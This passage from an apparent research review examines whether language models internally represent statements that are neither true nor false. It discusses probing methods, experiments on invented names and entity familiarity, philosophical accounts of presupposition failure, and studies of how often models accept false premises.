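| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | μ + t_G − t_P |
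| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | μ − t_G + t_P |

A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements subtracts the second row from the first, which gives the direction t_G + t_P, apart from a factor of 2. On this direction, "Paris is not in Japan" scores |t_G|² − |t_P|² relative to the average, where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. The probe correctly labels the sentence true if t_G is longer, but labels it false if t_P is longer. If they are equally long, the score is in the middle, and this true sentence looks like one that lacks a truth value.

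The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage. Researchers who want to compare a suspected gap with its negation are better off using the general direction, t_G, at a layer where it is strong.

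The formula has no value for gaps because τ is always +1 or −1. The simplest extension, setting τ to 0, would put a gap and its negation at the average for their topic. Researchers could easily produce this result by accident. Bürger and colleagues subtract each dataset's average before classifying its statements, which is reasonable when half are true and half are false. In a dataset containing only gaps, the same step would put the average gap exactly at the midpoint, regardless of how the model represented it. To avoid this, the subtracted average has to come from true and false statements of the same form as the gaps.

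### More dimensions of truth do not add up to a gap

Two dimensions were enough for the statements that Bürger and colleagues tested. After they averaged the hidden states for each topic and truth value, two directions explained more than 60% of the remaining variation. They found no important third direction when they added statements with "and" and "or". They caution that other kinds of statement might reveal one, and none of the statements in their data lacked a truth value.

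Later work has found more than two directions. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions that each control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. For each set, they removed random mixtures of the directions from the model's hidden states and counted how often a correct "Yes" became "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed every time with sets of up to five directions. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

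These extra dimensions do not amount to a third truth value. Yu and colleagues blocked every output except "Yes" and "No" and selected directions by how well they switched the model between the two, so they could not have found a direction that made the model object to a statement's assumptions. The general and narrow truth directions described by Ying and colleagues also separate true statements from false ones. A model could therefore have many truth directions without having any that represent gaps.

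### Four possible arrangements

There are at least four ways in which a model could represent gaps. An example with invented numbers makes them easier to compare. Suppose that hidden states had three numbers, with ordinary truths at (1, 0, 0) and ordinary falsehoods at (−1, 0, 0), and ignore polarity. Two different kinds of gap might then land here:

| Arrangement | "The present king of France is bald" | "The number seven is asleep" |
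|---|---|---|
| Grouped with falsehoods | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Midway between true and false | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| One direction shared by all gaps | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| A different direction for each kind | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

A binary probe reads only the first number. It gives both sentences a score of −1 in the first row, the same as an ordinary falsehood, and 0 in all the others. So it cannot distinguish the last three arrangements, even though the model represents gaps very differently in each.

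Suppose researchers train a mean-difference probe to separate sentences about nonexistent kings from an equal mix of true and false sentences, then test it on category errors like the one about the number seven. The mix averages (0, 0, 0).

If the model groups gaps with falsehoods, the probe's direction is (−1, 0, 0), and the probe will flag every ordinary falsehood along with the category errors.

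If statements without a truth value lie midway between true and false ones, their average is identical to the average of the true and false statements combined, so a probe based on the difference between these averages has no direction. Logistic regression would not help, because no single threshold can separate the middle of a line from both ends. Researchers would need two thresholds on the truth direction, and the same two should also work for category errors.

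If all gaps share a direction, the probe finds (0, 2, 0). The sentences about kings score 4 and the mixture scores 0, so the threshold is 2. The category errors also score 4, so the probe correctly flags them, without flagging ordinary truths or falsehoods.

If each kind has its own direction, the probe again learns (0, 2, 0). It classifies every sentence about kings correctly but misses every category error, because category errors score 0.

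A real model could combine these simplified cases. Gaps might score low on the truth direction and also share a direction of their own, for example at (−1, 2, 0). Or only some kinds of gap might share a direction.

A failed transfer is also weaker evidence for separate directions than it seems, since Ying and colleagues still found a shared direction by training on all their domains together. For gaps, though, success after joint training would prove little, because the direction (0, 2, 2) in the last row of the table detects both kinds of gap but is only the sum of two unrelated directions. A better test is to train a probe on several kinds of gap and test it on a kind left out of training. A sum of the directions for the training kinds would miss a new kind that has its own direction.

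Researchers can also compare the angles between two probes' directions, but ordinary angles can mislead because hidden states vary along relatively few directions and the others add noise. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, the ordinary similarity measure explained 56% of the differences in how well probes transferred, while a measure that gives more weight to directions with more variation explained 98%.

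### Comparing a statement with its negation

The negation-pair test compares the scores that a probe for the general truth direction gives to a statement and its negation. It is useful because an ordinary falsehood has a true negation, unlike a statement that lacks a truth value.

| How the model treats the statement | Statement | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary falsehood | low | high |
| Gap grouped with falsehoods | low | low |
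| Gap midway between true and false | middle | middle |
| Gap with a shared or separate direction | not fixed | about the same as the statement |

A model might treat "not" as exclusion negation, so that negating a statement with no truth value produces a true one. The original statement would then score low and its negation high, as with an ordinary falsehood. Researchers can avoid "not" by pairing sentences whose predicates exclude each other and cover every case, such as "The present king of France has a sibling" and "The present king of France is an only child." Both sentences are affirmative, so the polarity-sensitive direction should also interfere less.

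Two low scores do not prove that there is a gap either. "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is in Peru" would both score low because both are false. Russell's analysis reads the sentences about the king as "there is a king of France and he has a sibling" and "there is a king of France and he is an only child". Both are false, so neither is a gap. Researchers should therefore also test these explicit versions. If the model represents them the same way as the originals, the scores fit Russell's view as well as Strawson's. Evidence of a separate direction for gaps would be harder to explain on Russell's view.

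### What would show that a model represents a gap

Philosophers have proposed standards for deciding when a model's internal states represent something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that hidden states represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if they could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for beliefs in particular, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

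For gaps, these proposals suggest four tests.

Decodability requires that a probe separate gaps from both truths and falsehoods that it has not seen. Herrmann and Levinstein propose measuring accuracy only on settled questions, and few claims about gaps are settled. A result can therefore show that a model's states match Strawson's labels, for example, but not that those labels are correct.

The probe should transfer to new topics and sentence forms. If it also transfers to a new kind of gap, the model may have a general representation of gaps. Even if the probe works on only one kind, the model could still represent that kind.

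Causal use means that changing the representation changes what the model does. In Harding's version of this test, the intervention must reduce the information about one property while leaving information about others roughly unchanged, and the model's performance must then get worse. If researchers removed a gap direction, the model should become less likely to point out that France has no king, but it should still answer correctly when asked where Paris is. Adding the direction to a sentence about the king of Norway should make the model more likely to say that Norway has no king, even though it has one. The test must allow answers other than "Yes" or "No", and the effect should be larger than that of a random direction of the same size.

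**Coherence under negation.** If a model represents a statement as a gap, it should also represent the statement's choice negation as a gap, and rewording the statement should not change this. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence is too strict here because it requires degrees of belief to follow the ordinary rules of probability, under which support for a statement and its negation adds up to 1. A model that correctly gave no support to either would fail this standard.

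Harding requires that a representation could be wrong, but it is less clear whether this requirement belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a system succeed at a task. Mistakes can still be useful evidence. If a model wrongly believed that Norway had no king, its hidden states for "The present king of Norway has a sibling" should look like its hidden states for sentences that lack a truth value. This similarity would suggest that the states depend on the model's information about kings, not just on the sentence's wording.

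### Why decodability alone is weak evidence

Decodability is the easiest of the four tests to run and to pass. A linear probe for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights and a threshold. If researchers want it to give each of 200 training sentences a particular score, they have 200 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which almost always have a solution, whatever the scores. So even if they labeled the sentences by tossing a coin, some linear probe would almost always sort them perfectly.

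Testing the probe on new sentences exposes this kind of memorization, since coin tosses follow no pattern. But a probe could also learn a pattern that has nothing to do with truth, such as whether a sentence is about royalty or cities, or whether it is long or short, and still do well on new examples. If all the gaps in a dataset are about kings and all the falsehoods are about cities, the probe is almost guaranteed to separate them. A probe may have less freedom to find such patterns than its number of weights suggests. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, though that is still a lot for a dataset with a few dozen gaps.

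Researchers therefore need to control for other properties that could separate gaps from true and false statements, starting with familiarity. "The present king of France is bald" appears in many philosophy texts, often beside the remark that it is neither true nor false, so a model may just recognize the quotation. "The present king of Uruguay has a sibling" is probably not in its training data, so that sentence may stand out because it is unfamiliar. Researchers can compare gaps with true and false statements about equally familiar or obscure subjects. They can also train a probe to separate familiar statements from unfamiliar ones and check whether it picks out gaps as well as a probe trained to find them.

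A related problem is that many gaps are unlikely sentences. A model will usually assign a much lower probability to "The number seven is asleep" than to "The number seven is even", and a probe might detect only this difference. Researchers can control for it by choosing gaps and falsehoods that the model gives similar probabilities. They can also repeat Marks and Tegmark's check with a probe trained on likely and unlikely text.

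To control for grammar, researchers can keep the sentence the same and change only the word that creates the gap. "The present king of France has a sibling" and "The present king of Norway has a sibling" have the same structure, but only Norway has a king. Researchers can also test the probe on countries that were not in its training data. A classifier given only the wording, like those Garg used, cannot determine from the name "Uruguay" whether the country is a monarchy, so a probe that succeeds must be using something the language model has learned. Even then, the probe might be detecting whether the country has a king rather than whether the sentence has a truth value. Testing it on "Uruguay has no king" helps distinguish these possibilities, because that sentence is true and therefore has a truth value.

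Harding describes a method by Hewitt and Liang for measuring how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Researchers assign arbitrary labels and check whether the same type of probe can learn them. For sentences about kings, they could toss a coin for each country and give every sentence about that country the same label. If a probe predicted these labels correctly for new sentences about the same countries, it would have memorized each country's label. An equally high score for detecting which of those sentences lack a truth value would then be no evidence that the model represents gaps.

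## Unknown statements compared with statements that are neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked for a third truth label inside language models by training probes on statements labelled true, false and "neither". Their probes picked out the "neither" statements very reliably. But the statements they labelled "neither" were ones that models have no information about, and many such statements are true or false. The result could mean that models represent truth-value gaps, that they represent their own ignorance, or only that unfamiliar words affect the hidden states.

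### A definition based on support

The study defines its labels by how strongly a model's knowledge supports a statement A and its negation. It sets a threshold, ζ, which is above 0.5 and at most 1. The statement is then:

- true if P(A) is at least ζ,
- false if P(not A) is at least ζ,
- neither if both are below ζ.

P(A) is the probability of A given what the model learned in training. With a threshold of 0.8, some invented cases come out like this:

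| Statement and the model's situation | P(A) | P(not A) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Riga is in Latvia", which the model knows | 0.99 | 0.01 | true |
| A claim the model thinks is probably true | 0.7 | 0.3 | neither |
| "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| "The present king of France is bald", represented as a gap | 0 | 0 | neither |

The last two rows get the same label for different reasons. Changing the threshold cannot separate them, because every allowed threshold is above 0.5. Adding the two probabilities would separate them, since the sum is 1 for the stars and 0 for the king.

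The label also depends on what the model has learned, whereas a truth-value gap does not. A small model might not have learned which country a village is in, while a larger one has, so the same claim would be "neither" for the small model and true for the larger one.

### Three datasets with invented names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets from simple templates, each with affirmative and negated statements:

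| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| City Locations | The city of Riga is located in Latvia | 7,252 |
| Medical Indications | Guaifenesin is indicated for the treatment of coughs | 6,903 |
| Word Definitions | Shouter is a type of a communicator | 8,500 |

Nobody outside the companies that train these models can check exactly which facts the training data contained. The researchers therefore used invented names to write statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago".

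A simple program made up the names by counting how often each short run of letters follows another in real names, then building new names with the same probabilities. With two-letter runs, "ability" breaks into "ab", "bi", "il" and so on. The program produced 500 city names. The researchers deleted those that appeared in a geographical database, leaving 310, and then those that a web search matched to a real city with a nearly identical name, leaving 219. They ran similar checks on the made-up drugs, diseases, countries and ordinary nouns.

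This method produces plausible names that models have almost certainly never seen. But every "neither" statement pairs two invented names, and no true or false statement contains any, so a probe could find all the "neither" statements by detecting unfamiliar words. The medical dataset makes this easier because it excludes real drugs and diseases whose names did not appear in a set of widely used text collections. This was reasonable for building a set of well-documented facts, but it also removed the real names that most resemble invented ones.

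### How the probe chooses its tokens

Most probes read only the last token of a statement. In ordinary text, though, the end of a claim isn't marked, and the most informative token may come earlier. The study's new probe, sAwMIL (Sparse Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), treats a statement as a "bag" of tokens that share one label, though only some of them can be informative. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, no token before "Latvia" can show whether the claim is true.

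The method trains three probes, each of which separates one label from the other two. For the label "true", training has three stages:

1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest possible margin between two groups. Every token in a false or "neither" statement should score −1 or less. In a true statement, the method does not yet know which tokens matter, so it sets a target only for their average. If one token out of eight scored 1 and the rest −1, the average would be −0.75, so that is the minimum for an eight-token statement. The classifier can miss these targets at a cost.
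2. Score every token in the true statements with this classifier. Keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring tokens, discard any that come before the claim is complete, and count all the others as negative examples.
3. Forget which tokens belong together, and train an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.

The researchers repeat this for "false" and "neither", then combine the three probes into one classifier that assigns a probability to each label.

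### Conformal prediction sets

Because a probe's scores are unreliable measures of confidence, the study adds conformal prediction, which compares each new statement with ones whose labels are known and produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess.

The researchers set aside some labelled statements for this purpose. For each of them they compute a misfit score, which measures how badly the correct label agrees with the probe:

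misfit = (1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

The misfit is 0 if the probe is certain of the correct label and 1 if it is certain of a wrong one. For a new statement, the method computes the misfit of each possible label and counts how many of the n past statements had a misfit at least as large. If k of them did, the label's share is (1 + k)/(1 + n). Labels with a share above 0.1 go into the set.

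Here is an invented example with 19 past statements and two new ones, X and Y:

| New statement | Label | Probability | Misfit | Past misfits at least as large | Share | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | true | 0.70 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.35 | yes |
| X | false | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| X | neither | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Y | true | 0.45 | 0.475 | 3 | 0.20 | yes |
| Y | false | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
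| Y | neither | 0.40 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.15 | yes |

The set for X contains only "true", so the probe gives that label. The set for Y contains two labels, so the probe abstains. It also abstains when a set is empty.

On average, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if new statements come from the same mix as past ones. The method does not guarantee 90% for each kind of statement.

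Abstaining and answering "neither" are different outcomes for the new probe. To compare it with binary probes, which have no "neither" label, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted those probes' abstentions as "neither". This generously gives binary probes a third answer, but it works only if the "neither" statements lie near the boundary between true and false. A binary probe rates a statement as a better fit for "true" the further it lies on the true side, so a "neither" statement far out on that side would count as very clearly true.

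### What the probes found in 16 models

The researchers tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The binary probes' confident labels for the invented statements varied widely between models. These are the labels that the mean-difference probe gave to statements about invented cities:

| Model | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
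| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% | 19% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the probe labels most of the invented statements false in one model and true in the other, even though the chat version is the same model with further training. This would be expected if the label depends on where unfamiliar material falls along a direction that was fitted to something else.

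The new probe did much better. The study measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels, 0 for guessing and −1 for labels that are always wrong in a two-way test. Averaged over the 16 models, the results were:

| Dataset | Mean-difference probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Medical Indications | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Word Definitions | 0.40 | 0.87 |

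These figures include every test statement, even those on which the new probe would normally abstain. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the new probe was trained on invented names and the binary probes were not. An ordinary support vector machine with three labels did about as well as the new probe when both read only the last token, so most of the improvement on that test seems to come from having examples of the third label rather than from the more elaborate treatment of tokens. The new probe's advantage was clearer on whole sentences or new topics.

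The classifier transferred fairly well between datasets. When trained on word definitions, it scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. When trained on cities, it scored 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word definitions. Such transfer is good evidence of a general signal for true and false statements, but much weaker evidence of one for "neither" statements, because all three datasets use invented names and a detector of strange words would also transfer.

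The models' answers were less accurate than the new probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave each model a multiple-choice question that included "neither" options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called 65% of the statements about invented cities incorrect and chose a "neither" option for only 27%, although the probe sorted that model's hidden states almost perfectly. Mistral-7B-Instruct chose "neither" for 90% of the same statements, but also for half of the ordinary falsehoods. So a model can call a statement false even when its hidden states clearly distinguish it from a falsehood.

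### The angle between true and false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one scale. They compared the directions of the "true" and "false" probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was negative but not close enough to −1 for the directions to be opposites.

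Another measure, effective rank, runs from 1 when two directions lie on one line to 2 when they are perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.93 for the new probe and 1.73 for the support vector machine trained on last tokens. Two directions can be far from perpendicular and still have an effective rank close to 2. Under the usual definition, two equally long directions 120 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.5) have an effective rank of 1.93.

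The angle also has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model places truths at (1, 0), falsehoods at the opposite point, (−1, 0), and statements about invented names at (0, 2). A mean-difference probe that separates truths from the other two groups has the direction (1.5, −1), because those groups average (−0.5, 1). The matching probe for falsehoods has the direction (−1.5, −1). The cosine between the two directions is about −0.38, and support vector machines would give −0.6. Both directions tilt away from the statements about invented names, so they are no longer opposites. A model with a single true-false line and a separate response to unfamiliar words would therefore produce the same kind of result.

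### Steering with the "true" direction

To find out whether models use these directions, the researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in". They added a probe's direction to the last token's hidden state or subtracted it, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia". They did the same for a random ending of equal length, because a crude intervention might affect the probability of every word.

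Suppose the right ending gains 0.5 when the researchers add the direction and loses 0.3 when they subtract it, a difference of 0.8. If the random ending gains 0.1 and loses 0.1, a difference of 0.2, then the effect specific to the right ending is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. The study divides this effect by the unexplained variation so that results are comparable across models.

At the larger of two doses, the new probe's "true" direction had an average effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. Its effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the mean-difference probe. The two-direction probe by Bürger and colleagues had nearly as large an average effect as the new one, at 0.411. The measure ignores the sign of the effect, so a push that made the right answer less likely would count the same as one that made it more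 likely.

All of these tests used directions for truth rather than the "neither" direction. They are evidence that models use something related to truth when they complete a sentence, but they don't show whether the "neither" direction affects what a model says. Researchers could test this by adding the "neither" direction to a question about Riga. The reply "I don't know where Riga is" would suggest that the direction represents ignorance, while "There is no such city" would fit a truth-value gap better.

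### Whether the invented statements are gaps

On some theories, the study's "neither" statements are neither true nor false. "Staakess" refers to nothing, just as "Pegasus" does, and van Fraassen treated simple statements about Pegasus as truth-value gaps. Russell's approach would make them false. A statement in Word Definitions that calls one invented noun a type of another probably makes no claim at all, which puts it closer to nonsense than to a truth-value gap.

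Even if the sentence about Staakess has no truth value, there is little reason to expect a model to represent it that way. Many small towns never appear in a model's training data, and Staakess could be one of them. The model should therefore treat both the truth of the sentence and the existence of the town as unknown. "The present king of France is bald" is a better test because models have learned that France has no king.

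Countries may be an exception. There are only about 200, so a model that knows them all could work out that Soldovadago is not one. A test could use this by pairing a real place with an invented one. The model could rule out that Riga is in Soldovadago, but not that Staakess is in Latvia. If the third signal responded much more strongly to the sentence about Riga, that would suggest the signal depends on whether something exists. The study's data cannot show this, because they always pair an invented city with an invented country.

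In one of the paper's examples, the researchers ran their probes on a sentence that makes no factual claim and so has no truth value. None of the three probes, including the one for "neither", labeled any of the sentence's tokens. The researchers present this as a success, since a good probe should ignore text that makes no claim. The result also suggests that the "neither" probe does not respond to the absence of a truth value as such, although a single example is weak evidence.

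An early version of the paper concluded that models have a third signal, distinct from those for true and false, for statements that are neither. The later, more cautious version describes the invented statements as stand-ins for missing knowledge and says they need further validation.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Other research shows that models do carry signals for whether they recognise a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. It classed a name as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if the model got everything wrong. All the names came from Wikidata, a public database, so even the unknown ones belonged to real things, and claims about them are true or false.

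The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group and not on the other. The best features worked across all four types of name and were clearest in the middle layers. The feature for unknown names also responded to invented ones, such as a player called Wilson Brown and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". It was active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The feature is probably not just detecting odd spelling, since "Wilson Brown" is made of ordinary words. It also does not separate real things from invented ones, since it responded to both.

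Unlike the "neither" direction, these features have been shown to affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused to answer almost every question. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly through attention, by making later parts of the model draw less information from the name. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the refusals the researchers counted, the model cited a lack of information, which suggests ignorance rather than a truth-value gap.

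A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts associated with it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Probes distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in every model. Yet under a strict standard, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. The signal that the probes detected also had almost no effect on what the models said. In 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once.

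A model may therefore need another signal for unknown claims about familiar things. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in a small Gemma chat model, a feature that was active on text about undisclosed or unresolved matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It also predicted the model's wrong answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The fire has a cause even though nobody has reported it yet, so this feature too seems to indicate missing information.

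### Obscure truths as a control

The clearest way to test these explanations is to use the names of real but obscure places. If the third signal tracks the lack of a truth value, it should appear for invented places but not for real villages that the model has no information about, because claims about real villages are true or false. If it tracks a lack of information, it should appear for both.

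Brzezinka made the closest comparison, but used questions about names rather than true and false statements. Probes separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000, and obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. With so few names, choosing the best layer can raise even a useless probe to about 0.73, so the difference between obscure and invented athletes is probably real but modest. Brzezinka attributes it to the form of the invented names, or to the model's partial familiarity with the real ones. These models therefore mainly separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and whether the person exists matters much less, if at all.

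Familiarity also comes in degrees, whereas a statement either has a truth value or lacks one. In a second paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka found that probe scores correlated with a name's popularity at 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, so the evidence for a graded signal depends on the model. Steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

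The Trilemma study's data contain a partial control. Half of its 1,400 real cities were the most populous ones, and the rest were chosen at random from other cities with at least 30,000 people. The probe labelled statements about cities almost perfectly, so it cannot have classed many of the smaller places as "neither". This is some evidence against the idea that the probe labels a statement "neither" whenever it contains an obscure name. But a model may well know which country a city of 30,000 people is in, or guess it from the spelling, so these cities may not be obscure enough to test the idea properly.

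A better control would use true statements about places that a model demonstrably knows nothing about, chosen by the method of Ferrando and colleagues. Their names should have the same number of tokens as the invented ones and be about as improbable. Researchers could then apply the existing "neither" probe without retraining it. Two further statements would help to separate the explanations:

| Statement | If the signal tracks gaps | If it tracks ignorance | If it tracks strange words |
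|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago | responds | responds | responds |
| A true claim about an unknown village with an odd name | no response | responds | responds |
| There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way | no response | responds | no response |
| The present king of France is bald | responds | no response | no response |

The Trilemma study includes only the kind of "neither" statement in the first row, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Current evidence favours unfamiliarity or ignorance over gaps, mainly because similar models have signals of unfamiliarity or ignorance that respond to real and invented names alike. A follow-up study added fictional names, which are useful because many of them are familiar to a model even though they refer to nobody.

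## Statements whose presupposition fails

"The present king of France is bald" avoids the main problem with invented cities because it is about a familiar country. The sentence is odd because it wrongly takes for granted that France has a king.

### The negation test

A presupposition is something that both a statement and its negation take for granted. "Mary stopped smoking" implies that she does not smoke now, and "Mary did not stop smoking" suggests that she still does, but both presuppose that she used to smoke. Similarly, "The king of France is bald" and "The king of France is not bald" both presuppose that France has a king.

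Ordinary implications fail this test. "Mary bought a red car" implies that she bought a car, but "Mary did not buy a red car" does not. Presuppositions also tend to survive in questions, such as "Did Mary stop smoking?", and after words like "perhaps". Linguists call this survival "projection".

A presupposition fails when it is false. In the sentence about the king, it fails because the description "the king of France" refers to nobody, which philosophers call reference failure. If Mary has never smoked, "Mary stopped smoking" also has a failed presupposition, but no reference failure, because Mary exists. Sentences like the one about Mary are useful in experiments because every name in them can refer to something familiar.

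### Four philosophers on the king of France

Gottlob Frege argued that someone who says "Kepler died in misery" presupposes that the name "Kepler" refers to someone, but does not assert it. If it were part of the assertion, the negation would be "Kepler did not die in misery, or the name 'Kepler' refers to nobody", and people do not mean that when they say "Kepler did not die in misery". On Frege's view, a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing can still express a thought, but neither the sentence nor its negation is true or false.

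P. F. Strawson reached a similar conclusion in 1950 from how people talk. If someone seriously said that the king of France was wise, a listener would probably point out that France has no king rather than reply "That's false". The question of whether he is wise would not arise. Strawson later accepted that some sentences about the king do seem false, such as "The exhibition was visited by the king of France", which is mainly about the exhibition. So even researchers who follow Strawson should not label every sentence about the king as lacking a truth value.

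Bertrand Russell broke "The present king of France is bald" into three claims: France has at least one king, it has at most one, and whoever is king is bald. The first claim is false, so the sentence is false. As *A Formulation of the Simple Theory of Types (for Isabelle)* explains, the meaning of the negation depends on the scope of "not". If "not" applies to the whole sentence, the negation says that France does not have exactly one king who is bald, which is true. If it applies only to "bald", the negation says that France has exactly one king and he is not bald, which is false. Russell can therefore explain why the negation often seems as unacceptable as the original, without giving up bivalence.

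Robert Stalnaker treated presupposing as something speakers do. A speaker presupposes that Mary used to smoke by treating this as common ground, something everyone in the conversation accepts. *CREPE* (2022), which introduced a widely used set of questions with false presuppositions, contrasts this pragmatic view with Strawson's semantic one. Stalnaker's account leaves open the truth value of a statement whose presupposition fails. If Mary has never smoked, "Mary stopped smoking" could be false and still presuppose that she once smoked.

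| View | The king of France is bald | The king of France is not bald |
|---|---|---|
| Frege and Strawson | neither | neither |
| Russell, "not" applied to the whole sentence | false | true |
| Russell, "not" applied only to "bald" | false | false |
| Stalnaker | left open | left open |

Stalnaker's approach also helps explain why listeners often accept presuppositions that are new to them. If a colleague says "I have to take my dog to the vet", most people assume that the colleague has a dog. Linguists call this accommodation. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) note in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that people are less likely to accommodate the presupposition if the colleague mentions a penguin instead.

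On all of these views, a good reply to the sentence about the king is that France has no king. A model's reply can therefore show whether the model accepts a presupposition, but not whether it represents the statement as false or as lacking a truth value.

### How often models accept false presuppositions

Sieker and colleagues asked three models 1,104 questions in German. Each question falsely took for granted that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One asked whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that its co-leader had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers used 23 words and constructions that trigger presuppositions, and put each of them in plain questions, negated questions and questions with words like "possibly". They asked every question three times and sorted the answers by hand:

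| Model | Rejected the presupposition | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

GPT-4o rejected the presupposition almost equally often in negated questions (84.9%) and plain ones (84.5%), as expected if presuppositions survive negation. Plausibility made a larger difference, with GPT-4o rejecting 94% of unlikely scenarios, such as a magic show, but only 74% of likely ones, such as a speech. Its answers may have reflected how plausible each event was, not information about whether it had happened. The study did not include versions that stated the same falsehoods outright, so it cannot show that presupposing them made them harder to reject.

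Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly a question commits itself to a claim. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five requests. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the neutral version asks the model to check it. The next mentions it as something the user has heard, and the third calls it widely accepted and asks for more evidence. The last two ask for an article and a report confirming it. The researchers used GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models they were testing, to judge whether each response agreed with the claim. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400 responses. These are the percentages of responses that correctly disagreed with false claims:

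| Model | Neutral | Mild | Confident | Article | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7 | 59.4 | 47.9 | 30.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 58.8 |

Reasoning helped, but accuracy still fell. The last two columns are weaker evidence about presupposition, since a model might write a one-sided article because the user asked for one. The fall between the neutral and confident versions is better evidence, although the confident version also asks for supporting evidence. On true claims, the accuracy of GPT-OSS without reasoning rose from 46.8% to 75.7% over the five versions, so stronger wording seems to make the model agree more often whether or not the claim is true. These models are all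 more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Accepting a premise is not always a mistake. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave models arithmetic problems with a fact missing. A small Gemma model pointed out that the fact was missing 87% of the time when the question asked for it, but only 49% of the time when the question supplied it as a premise. Nothing in the problems supported these premises, but they were not shown to be false, and Madiraju notes that going along with them is cooperative in ordinary conversation.

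In one example, a man called Jones was born in Ohio, and the model had to give a total in dollars. It replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead included the premise that Jones sold each item for $3, the model calculated a total of $42 without comment. A model may therefore accept a premise even when it can recognise that the original problem does not support it.

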